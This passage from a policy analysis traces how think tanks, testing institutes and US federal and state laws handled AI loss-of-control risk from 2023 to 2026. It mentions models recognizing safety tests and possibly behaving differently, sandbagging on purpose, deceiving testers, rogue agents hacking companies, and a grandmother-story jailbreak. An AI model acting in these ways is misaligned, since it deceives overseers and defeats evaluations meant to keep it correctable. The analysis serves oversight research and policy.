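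A CSIS event on January 30 had a similar emphasis. Allen moderated a discussion between the French and Indian ambassadors about the Paris and New Delhi summits. The Wadhwani Foundation, the charity of the AI center's donor, praised India's large-scale deployment and light-touch regulation in its account of the event, *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities*. In April, CSIS covered the New Delhi summit's results in *Outcomes from the India AI Summit* (2026), a half-hour session with a World Bank adviser at a development conference.

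CSIS now lists Adamson and Caroli, like Frank, as former staff, which may partly explain why its later commentary differs from Caroli's criticism a year earlier. But Adamson and Caroli had not asked for loss of control to return to the agenda either, so their successors did not abandon an earlier CSIS recommendation on it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report on frontier AI that governments commissioned at Bletchley kept attention on frontier risk. It was produced under Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, to give officials a common body of evidence. The second full edition (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) came out on February 3, 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations backed the project. The report summarizes evidence and, by design, makes no policy recommendations.

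Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, highlighted several of the report's findings. On misuse, 23 percent of the high-performing AI tools for biology could help someone cause harm, and AI agents had reached the top 5 percent in cybersecurity competitions. Models were also learning to tell a safety evaluation from ordinary use, which is the finding most relevant to loss of control. A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily intend to deceive anyone, but it may behave differently outside the test, so its good results give developers less assurance.

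Allen discussed the report on February 10 with Stephen Clare, its co-lead writer, and Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who wrote the section on technical safeguards. CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) announces the discussion as an episode of the center's podcast. It lists a comparison with the first edition, the findings on safeguards and the implications for policy as topics, and does not mention loss of control.

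Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, covered the session for China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state. Casper said that developers of closed models had "a pretty rich toolkit" for making them safe, while for open models the main obstacles included risk management and governance. Clare said the writers had much more evidence to rely on than at the time of Bletchley, and urged policymakers to understand a "potentially quite wild situation". Xu quotes neither of them on loss of control, though it may have come up during the hour-long conversation.

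Ten days later Allen moderated a panel in New Delhi that included Clare, and introduced the report as the foundation for all conversations about AI governance over the next year. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) has a transcript and summary. Allen recalled that the only good news on safety at Bletchley had been "at least we're all here talking about it". By 2026, he said, researchers had techniques that demonstrably increased safety, and policymakers had to make sure companies used them.

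Clare had supplied the evidence for this optimism. A few years earlier, he said, a user could get a recipe for a Molotov cocktail by asking a chatbot to retell a grandmother's bedtime story about making them. At the start of 2025, British government testers could defeat a new model's safeguards within minutes, but they needed seven to ten hours with the latest models. Twelve companies had published frameworks for managing frontier risks. Clare added that skilled people could still break the safeguards and that companies applied them unevenly.

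Safeguards against misuse have improved. The British testers measured how long a model can refuse a determined person, which is little evidence of what the model would do unprompted. Evidence on loss of control could include how often agents exceed their instructions, or whether a model behaves the same way when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Fattahi's summary suggests that this consistency had become harder to establish. So, of the two risks in the Bletchley Declaration, Allen's contrast between 2023 and 2026 holds for misuse but is doubtful for loss of control.

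Another panelist, Shana Mansbach of the policy group Fathom, did include control in her proposal. She wanted governments to set goals for AI systems, including "controllability and interpretability", and to authorize independent organizations to check whether companies met them. A company that passed would have some protection in court, since judges would presume that it had taken proper care. Allen compared this to AS9100, an aerospace quality standard. He had worked at a rocket company, where many customers would not buy from a supplier without the certificate.

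That incentive works for products because a bank or hospital can refuse to buy an unverified system. Like the market forces Frank described in 2023, it does not affect a model that its developer keeps for internal use, so a government that adopted Mansbach's plan would also have to require checks on those models.

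## Proposals for AI safety institutes and their international network

Allen and Adamson called the spread of AI safety institutes the main achievement of the Seoul summit, and CSIS soon published an interview and a full report on the institutes. An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government body that researches and tests advanced AI models. The United States and Britain announced the first two at Bletchley Park, where governments named both misuse and loss of control as dangers. If the institutes tested for both, anyone who argued for stronger institutes was also helping to address loss of control, whether or not they used the term.

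### How the US institute worked

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, explained its work to Allen in a July 31, 2024, interview that appears in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set many of the institute's tasks. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specializes in measurement.

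Kelly said the institute would test new models before release, publish guidance on testing and safeguards, and research open questions, such as why models produce the outputs they do. She wanted each activity to inform the others, so that a research finding could change a test and a test result could change the guidance. She admitted that government bodies rarely combine all three.

The institute was not a regulator and could not compel companies to act. Allen suggested that its guidance might still influence the market, because a bank's chief technology officer could ask Google or Microsoft whether they followed it before offering their models to the bank's customers.

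Allen also asked why the government needed its own experts if companies already wanted to sell safe products. Kelly replied that the stakes were high, that different laboratories and nonprofits were producing different standards, and that federal agencies had knowledge the companies lacked. The defense and intelligence agencies understand hacking, for example, and the health and energy departments understand biological threats. This knowledge is a strong reason for government to test for misuse, but a weaker one for it to test for loss of control, since no agency has decades of experience with AI systems that resist correction. On loss of control, the government's main advantage would be its independence from the companies. Kelly's head of safety, Paul Christiano, did have relevant expertise, as one of the inventors of reinforcement learning with human feedback, the training method whose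 limits Frank had described after Bletchley.

The institute had just published draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Kelly said it dealt with deliberate misuse, such as forged content, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. To illustrate the cyber risk, Allen said he had once spent months learning enough programming to write a simple game, and that a commercial language model had recently written the same game at once from a plain English description. People who want to attack computer systems but lack the skill could benefit in the same way.

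Neither Allen nor Kelly raised loss of control. Allen came closest when he mentioned the open letter calling for a pause in AI research and asked Kelly what she would tell people who think safety means slowing down. She answered, "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation." Allen agreed, saying that few people would buy an electric car with a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames. Their argument answers the worry that safety is bad for business, but the letter's supporters wanted time to solve the safety problem, and buyers' reluctance to adopt unsafe products does not provide that time.

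### The CSIS report of October 2024

Allen and Adamson wrote CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) to advise the institutes before their first joint meeting, in San Francisco that November. The network had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some, including Kenya and Australia, had not yet said whether they would set up an institute.

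The survey of the network's members drew on public documents and private conversations with officials. Most annual budgets were around $10 million, but the British institute had about £50 million ($65 million). The US government had asked Congress for an additional $47.7 million for its institute and related AI work, and Canada had pledged about $36 million over an unstated period. The established institutes each employed 20 to 30 people, most of them technical experts, and the EU's safety unit expected to have about 50.

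The survey also found nine functions that an institute might perform. Most members planned to do the first seven:

1. research on safety tools
2. developing and distributing evaluations
3. testing AI systems
4. publishing standards and guidelines
5. spreading their findings to the public
6. forming consortia of researchers and companies
7. promoting safety guidelines abroad

The other two functions were investigating breaches of domestic regulations, which only the EU would do, and encouraging innovation at home. The list covers activities rather than risks, so an institute could perform all seven common functions without testing whether a model tries to escape supervision.

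The report's text does not use the phrase "loss of control". Allen and Adamson took their definition of AI safety from the Bletchley Declaration and limited it to the most advanced systems. They described the risks as ranging "from deepfakes to the use of AI for bioterrorism" and added that new ones would emerge. Both examples are misuse, and the CSIS version leaves out the problems of control that the declaration included alongside misuse.

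A related idea appears in the technical background, where Allen and Adamson divided technical safety into assurance (understanding why a model behaves as it does), robustness (keeping it reliable in difficult conditions) and specification (designing it to produce the intended results). The boat that crashed to collect points, which Ding described to the Senate, was a failure of specification. But the paper did not explain what might happen if specification failed in a very capable system, so a reader new to the subject would not have learned that this was a danger separate from terrorism or fraud.

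They compared AI safety to the brakes on a car. Nobody would dare to drive fast without brakes, and people would likewise adopt AI sooner if they knew they could pause it, stop it or change its course. This passage comes closest to addressing loss of control, since the driver of a car without brakes cannot stop it. But a car does not resist its controls, and neither does electricity, which Allen had invoked in the Senate. A mechanic can check the brakes by pressing the pedal, whereas a developer checking that an AI agent can be stopped must consider whether the agent will interfere. The comparison also assumes that working brakes exist, and participants at Bletchley had been unable to say whether future AI systems would have them.

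The report ends with nine questions about the network and a recommendation on each.

| Question for the network | Recommendation by Allen and Adamson |
|---|---|
| What should it work on first? | A few achievable projects: a research agenda, then common testing methods |
| What should it produce? | A statement of its goals and scope, and perhaps a full list of the risks members will test for |
| By when? | The San Francisco meeting in November 2024 and the Paris summit in February 2025 |
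| How should members cooperate? | Regular meetings, perhaps every six months, starting with research exchanges |
| Should members specialize? | Not yet, but later according to their expertise, capacity and funding |
| Should the AI summits remain its main venue? | Yes, for as long as they continue |
| Who should lead it? | Members that contribute the most, with the United States aiming to earn the lead |
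| How should it relate to bodies such as the G7 and the OECD? | Supply technical expertise and avoid duplicating their work |
| Should it admit more countries? | Yes, if they can show that they would contribute, with partnerships for others |

Most of this is sensible administrative advice that would have suited a network concerned with any risk. The second recommendation was a chance to address loss of control. Five months earlier, at Seoul, ministers from most of these governments had recognized that a model's tendency to evade human oversight could pose severe risks. A list of risks to test for could have given the network the task of testing for this tendency, but Allen and Adamson did not suggest any entries.

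They repeated their earlier observation that safety was becoming less prominent on the summits' agenda. They now saw this as an opportunity to change the rhetoric of AI safety from "doom and gloom" to "safety for trust, adoption, and innovation", which they called far more politically salient. There was a practical case for this, because a body with 30 staff and no legal powers depends on the goodwill of politicians and companies. But trust is a poor guide to which risks deserve attention. Customers' trust depends on the failures they see, such as offensive answers or leaked data, so an institute that set its priorities to build trust would address loss of control last.

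Allen and Adamson also wanted the United States to help shape safety norms because the EU might apply them to American companies. The EU had until May 2025 to write codes of practice for the largest models, and almost all the developers were American. In his interview with Kelly, Allen had imagined a safety score on which Europe might require a 10 and America a 5. He said companies would benefit if both measured the score the same way, even if they set different limits. Much of CSIS's work emphasizes competition with China, but the concern here was European regulation, and the report does not discuss Chinese AI.

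CSIS disclosed at the end of the report that Microsoft had funded it. Microsoft had an interest in the subject, since it belonged to the US institute's consortium and had joined Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and others on October 21 in asking Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis. Allen and Adamson cited that letter as evidence of industry support. But Allen had already endorsed the argument about trust and adoption in July, so we don't need the funding to explain the report's emphasis.

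### What others wanted from the network

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, saw the same trend in the summits and gave the opposite advice. Its *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes* (October 24, 2024) asked the institutes to "reclaim safety as the focus of international conversations on AI". It argued that countries can handle subjects such as culture and the future of work on their own, but that without agreement on safety, the least careful country would put all the others at risk. The institutes had the expertise and the access to make that case to heads of state.

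This proposal would have required more of the institutes than Allen and Adamson's did, but it too describes the danger only in general terms, as AI models that are becoming "more sophisticated and dangerous". Restoring safety to the agenda would have helped with loss of control only if governments still understood safety to include that risk.

IAPS, the research group that later reviewed the New Delhi summit, examined the technical problem in more detail. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed that the network choose work that was urgent, suited to the institutes' skills and better done together. They picked information sharing, evaluations, and standards, especially for the safety frameworks that AI companies had promised at Seoul, only three of which had appeared. They wrote that evaluations were far from solved,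 and that existing methods could not adequately assess whether AI systems might act autonomously in unexpected ways.

In that sentence, Adan and colleagues identified a gap in the institutes' ability to test for loss of control, which the CSIS report did not do. They did not turn this into a program, since their examples of what evaluations cover were cyber, chemical and biological misuse, and they did not ask the network to prioritize autonomy. They were also more open on membership than the CSIS report. They suggested that individual Chinese researchers or university centers might join as associates or observers, and that AI companies should be observers only, to avoid the appearance that industry had captured the network.

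### Whether one set of tests covers both risks

CSIS did not need to name loss of control if an institute's thorough misuse testing would detect it anyway. This works best for hacking, because the skill that lets a model break into a company's network for a criminal could also help it get out of a sealed test environment or copy itself to another computer. The government can learn something about both dangers from one test of that skill, and a model that fails the test completely is unlikely to pose either.

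The limits of capability testing became clear in 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The breaches provided new information, that an agent may decide to hack a company while working on something else. Tests of hacking powers can only show whether it is able to.

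In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions for evaluating how AI models could be misused in chemistry. It developed the questions with the US government's testing center, the successor to Kelly's institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesizing chemicals, which call for knowledge that has both good and bad uses. Testers want to know a model's "uplift", meaning how much it adds to what a novice could do alone, and whether it declines to answer when it should.

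About 30 frontier models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Many recognized that a question could have harmful uses and answered it anyway. Developers can address this by training models to refuse such questions or by limiting who may ask them.

Such a test focuses on the human user, while tests for deception, sabotage or autonomy examine the model's own conduct. To look for deception, testers might give a model a task it cannot complete honestly and compare its account of the work with what it did. To look for sabotage, they might give it a chance to damage a project unnoticed. To study autonomy, they might measure how long it can work without help and record any unauthorized actions. These tests have no answer key, and the evidence is often in the steps the model takes.

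Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, described a weakness of older agent tests in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Older tests of an agent that books flights, for example, check only whether it booked the right flight. An agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way, and only someone who examined every step would notice.

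A model's awareness of being tested also matters more for tests of conduct than for tests of knowledge. The correct way to synthesize a compound is the same whether or not the model is being tested, but honest conduct during a test is good evidence only if the model would behave the same way elsewhere. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can recognize a test, and it is doubtful that those models would. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. In the same article, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford doctoral candidate Anka Reuel called the situation "a mess" and said that evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents.

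This weakness affects misuse testing too. A model that could recognize a chemistry test and deliberately answer badly would seem harmless to the people deciding whether to release it. Testers can trust a low score only if they have some reason to think the model did not underperform on purpose. An institute that neglects research on deception may therefore eventually lose confidence in its weapons-related testing.

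Tests for misuse and tests of agent behavior may need different versions of a model. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US center examine their models before release, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Those versions are the right choice for testing misuse because they show the most a skilled attacker could get out of the model. A tester who wants to know how an agent will behave in a customer's office needs the version the customer will receive, with the same instructions and tools.

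The remedies also differ. According to NPR, developers who find a dangerous skill might restrict what the public can ask the model to do, while those who find that a model lies or does things it wasn't told to do might disclose the behavior or delay the release.

Both kinds of testing need engineers, secure computers, agreements with companies and software for running experiments, such as the British institute's Inspect platform. One institute can therefore do both at a lower cost than two could. This is a good argument for the institutions that CSIS supported, but one kind of test cannot replace the other. Whether an institute tests for loss of control depends on its instructions, and the US institute received new instructions in 2025.

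### The new American mandate

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint did not fit the institute Kelly had described, which had no power to regulate.

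The center stayed within NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its role in testing. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The last duty is a blunter version of the CSIS argument that the United States should influence the safety norms Europe might apply to American companies.

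The word "demonstrable" made it harder to prioritize loss of control. Officials can demonstrate that a model will explain how to make a poison by asking it to. For loss of control, in 2025 they had staged tests of misbehavior but few real incidents, so a center that waited for proof would have postponed work on the subject. The Commerce Department did tell the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems, where the suspected cause would be a hostile government. That instruction did not cover an American model that deceived its own developers.

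Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation and found the statement's language somewhat contradictory. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. His group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had helped organize the companies' letters to Congress and had good reason to stress continuity. He was largely right about misuse, since the three named risks match the ones Kelly had discussed with Allen. Work on loss of control had been a very small part of the institute's public agenda in 2024, so the new mandate had little of it to remove.

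Allen and Adamson of CSIS had advised a message of trust, adoption and innovation, which they hoped would win political support for safety. The new administration accepted innovation but dropped the word "safety". The message may have helped the institute survive, since a government hostile to regulation could have closed it, but the message gave officials no reason to protect research on loss of control.

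### The network after San Francisco

The international network soon followed. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a new focus that reflected members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The headline of Hersey and Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, presents the renaming as part of a wider pattern.

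Britain became the network's coordinator. Allen and Adamson had recommended that each member's influence depend on its contributions and that the United States earn the lead. By that standard, Britain had a stronger claim than the United States, since it had by far the largest budget in their survey.

The network acted on one of their proposals, a common approach to testing in the medium term. In July 2026 members met in Seoul and released a document on best practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents together with questions that remain open. UK AISI wrote there that trust and adoption depend on a shared understanding of why AI systems behave as they do. The network would learn more about loss of control by studying this seriously than by keeping "safety" in its name and testing only for weapons.

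The United States had different priorities for the network, which NIST described as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The San Diego discussions were about automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests. These work well for question sets such as DualChem, but a person may need to study what an agent did to judge whether it deceived its operators.

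### The American center in 2026

CAISI did some work related to control. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards to make AI agents secure and able to work with one another, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Secure agents are harder for outsiders to hijack, which mainly protects against misuse, though standards for agents could later cover how people stop them.

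In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Companies had asked for this in 2024. The best reason for it, given in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, is that a legal basis would help protect the center from political influence while officials in several parts of the administration competed to control it.

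By then the center needed protection. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. By late November Cairncross had lost that post, and MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would fill it temporarily.

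The center receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, or about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. This matches the typical budget in the 2024 CSIS survey, even though the Biden administration had requested a large increase. In his 2023 testimony, Murdick of CSET favored modest beginnings and sustained research funding. The American institute started small but did not get the sustained funding.

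It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress asked why. Allen and Adamson had hoped that institutes would do for AI what the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does for cars. That agency crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of up to five stars, and manufacturers advertise the good ones. This works because buyers can see the results. If the center found that a model had misled its testers, customers and other governments would now have to learn of it from the company.

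## Analysis of US executive orders and frontier-model law

The American testing center can examine only the models that companies choose to share. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, the week of the Bletchley summit, went further by requiring developers to report their largest models to the government. It was in force for less than fifteen months, but state legislators still use its reporting threshold.

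### What Executive Order 14110 required

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. For example, such a model might help amateurs make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The definition lists loss of control alongside weapons and hacking, which neither Allen nor Murdick had done in the Senate six weeks earlier.

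The Commerce Department had 90 days to require developers of such models to report their training plans, who held the finished models, how those models were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance on these tests, companies had to report any results on biological weapons, software attacks, attempts to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", which would make a model much harder to switch off.

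However, this interim duty covered only tests that a company had run, so a developer that had never checked for self-replication had nothing to report about it. The reporting provisions also did not let officials hold back a model that did badly in testing, a power Alstott had proposed.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure Alstott had given the Senate. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about twelve days and the biological one in less than 17 minutes.

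The biological threshold addresses misuse, as does a related instruction that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. The general duty also mostly addresses misuse, but the definition and the list of tests both explicitly include loss of control.

### How a compute threshold works and where it fails

CSET had considered this kind of rule before Biden signed the order. In the summer of 2023 it ran workshops with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington research center. That October, Toner and Timothy Fist, a CNAS fellow, published their own conclusions. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI had given technical advice, and Toner was then an unpaid member of OpenAI's board.

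A regulator first has to decide what "frontier" means. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Fist explained that it can mean either the models pushing the limits of what AI can do or every model above a fixed level of danger. They preferred the first definition, which moves as AI advances, because they saw the main problem as uncertainty about what the next models would be able to do. The fixed definition would eventually cover models far behind the leaders.

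Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is a convenient way to identify those leading models. For a given type of model, more compute usually means more ability. Officials can define and check it fairly easily, and a high threshold exempts small developers, since the largest training runs in 2023 cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts, so officials can learn about a model before it is trained, which is earlier than tests of ability allow.

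Toner and Fist still doubted that compute would suffice as the only criterion for long. Developers might find methods that need less of it, and strict rules would encourage them to count it in ways that kept them under the limit. They compared this to people splitting large payments because American banks must report transactions above $10,000. They suggested adding other criteria, such as a model's test scores, cost or number of users, and thought the regulator would need authority to update the criteria regularly.

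Their worry about new methods soon became relevant. The paper *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes reports that leading companies were struggling to improve models by enlarging pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Experts disagreed about those reports, but capabilities were still improving. If the gains come from something other than larger pretraining runs, a rule that counts training operations will miss some of them.

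In mid-2026, Caroli and Mehta inferred in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* that American laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations would in practice cover only three models. As of May, the research group Epoch AI listed only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above that figure. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26, which is enough for the strictest tier of the EU's AI Act. Three is probably an undercount, since Epoch relies on outside estimates, while developers know their own totals. The report also defines the unit as operations per second, which is a speed, whereas the thresholds for models count total operations in training.

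A compute threshold is also limited as a guard against loss of control, because two models that use the same amount of compute can differ completely in whether they accept correction. Officials can use the threshold to decide which models to examine, but it helps only if somebody then examines how those models behave.

Toner and Fist wanted the government to begin by requiring developers to register frontier models and report their compute, design, test results and safety practices. They thought mandatory tests and licenses were premature, because experts had not agreed on which tests to run and agencies lacked staff who understood AI, but that rules against model theft were closer to ready. They also considered protections for whistleblowers and a system for companies to share lessons from incidents.

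They opened the post by warning that models might help attackers "or could even autonomously replicate and cause harm". They justified the registry by uncertainty about future models, which applies to both risks. The registry could also cover models a company kept for itself, since they suggested making it illegal for anyone to use an unregistered model. But they did not propose that developers report whether a model deceives its testers or resists shutdown.

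### SB 1047 and CSET's study of assumptions

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down completely, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from weapons, major cyberattacks, and crimes of similar scale by a model acting without human oversight. Companies that rented out computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut them off.

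Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the threshold, but less so of the shutdown rule, which would have been useful whichever models the bill covered. The bill was based on concerns about misuse for weapons and hacking, but the shutdown rule addressed loss of control directly, and none of the other proposals discussed here went as far.

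CSET's fullest treatment of the bill came more than a year after the veto. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared it with OpenAI's 2023 safety policy, a plan by civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, and a framework by Senator Romney and three colleagues. The paper examined what would have to be true for each of the five to work, without recommending any of them. Four depended on the government having enough technical staff, and four on there being enough capable outside auditors, and the paper gave reasons to doubt both. All five needed some way for governments, developers and users to share information, so a legislator who couldn't decide between them could fund that first.

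This is useful advice for a divided legislature, and it resembles Murdick's search for common ground in 2023. But it disadvantages loss of control as an issue. Narayanan and colleagues found that only SB 1047 assumed that developers can completely shut down a model. Under their method, shutdown is therefore a sign that agreement may be difficult, while watermarks, which two or three proposals assumed to be effective, count as common ground. Whether a company can stop its own model is a factual question worth answering even if only one proposal depends on it, and the government could pay researchers to answer it.

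They also suggested that the proposals shared a concern with catastrophe probably because of a fear that AI would strengthen malicious actors. That explanation fits the Romney framework, which would have licensed models based on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks. The framework focuses on misuse, although the senators later turned it into a bill whose title, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, suggests competition. The explanation fits OpenAI's policy less well. CSET's summary of that policy includes tests for power-seeking behavior and research on aligning superintelligence, both of which concern the behavior of the AI itself.

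### What survived the repeal of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, through an order whose title called for rescinding "harmful" actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers no longer had to tell the government under Biden's order that they were training a very large model, or that a test had shown the model could replicate itself.

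The testing institute and the threshold of 10^26 operations both outlasted Biden's executive order. Caroli and Mehta call the order the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI, and point out that most state bills still use its threshold. Negotiators of the EU's AI Act had also used it as a benchmark. Caroli and Mehta credit California with being the first state to add loss of control to its list of risks, but the order had already included the evasion of human control two years earlier. They could have cited this federal precedent for treating that risk separately to an administration skeptical of state laws.

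Searches found one CSET response, the entry for the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in AGORA, the center's public archive of AI laws and policies. The archive's editors marked the order as especially important or interesting, and as "now defunct". The entry takes no position on the repeal.

The repeal also showed the risk of relying on an executive order, which the next president can cancel in a day. A statute lasts longer but is harder to update. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that agencies can revise definitions faster than Congress can amend laws. One solution would be a statute that requires reporting and lets an agency set the exact threshold.

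### The AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and it proposes that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award federal money. It also recommends that the government "invest in AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs" and support an ecosystem for evaluating AI. Interpretability and control research could help people understand why a model misbehaves and stop it, so this recommendation is more directly relevant to loss of control than the new mandate the testing center received a month earlier.

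Caroli and Mehta argued that the line continued earlier American policy and matched the aims of several state bills. They also observed that the administration had given few details of how it would carry out the policy. The lack of detail matters because a research priority may come to nothing without a budget or a responsible agency.

But when they concluded that state laws agreed with the plan, the aims they listed all concerned misuse: security against malicious actors, fewer cyberattacks, and preventing people from making weapons without authorization. They could have used the line on control to defend the parts of state law that deal with loss of control, but didn't. Searches found neither CSET's reading of the plan nor the text of any advice that either center sent the White House while officials were drafting it.

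### The state laws that followed

After Newsom's veto, Wiener wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers that had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. Developers must publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. The comparison below draws on CSIS and, for the audit and shutdown rules in SB 1047, on Narayanan and colleagues.

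| Bill | Status by mid-2026 | Loss of control a listed risk? | Outside evaluation | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Not separately | Required | Required |
| California SB 53 | Law | Yes | Developer says whether it used one | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Yes, by a late amendment | Developer says whether it used one | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved | Yes | Required | Not required |
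| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending | No | Required | Not required |

The bill that required shutdown did not list loss of control as a separate risk. Later laws list it but have dropped the shutdown rule, the measure most specific to that risk. They still require a company to say how it will manage the listed risks, including loss of control, but a company can comply with a weak plan if it publishes the plan and follows it.

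Caroli and Mehta called full shutdown the "most draconian" measure and attributed its disappearance to opposition from industry and others. They did not ask legislators to restore it. They were more critical of the measures that had won broad support, which they described as a "minimum common denominator." They argued for legal duties instead of voluntary promises if the goal was to prevent weapons attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control.

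Two of their recommendations would help with loss of control. The first was to protect whistleblowers, which they considered cheap and effective, and they regretted that New York had removed this protection. Employees are often the only people who can see how a model behaves inside its developer's network, so protecting them addresses a gap in Frank's market forces and Mansbach's certificates. The second was to let officials designate a smaller model as dangerous, as the EU can, which would partly answer Newsom's objection to SB 1047. They recommended this to keep the law up to date and its coverage accurate, so it isn't tied to any one of the three risks.

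### Mehta's argument against targeting state laws

In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The stated purpose of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is American leadership in AI, which according to the order will bring security and "dominance across many domains".

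Mehta criticized the order the next day in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* (2025). He agreed that fifty sets of rules could become a burden. States had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year and passed over 100, and conflicting privacy laws already cost small companies a lot. But he found little evidence that state AI laws had slowed development. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on such laws from a budget bill, and Congress had tried and failed for more than twenty years to pass a national privacy law. He supported overriding state laws only as part of a federal framework.

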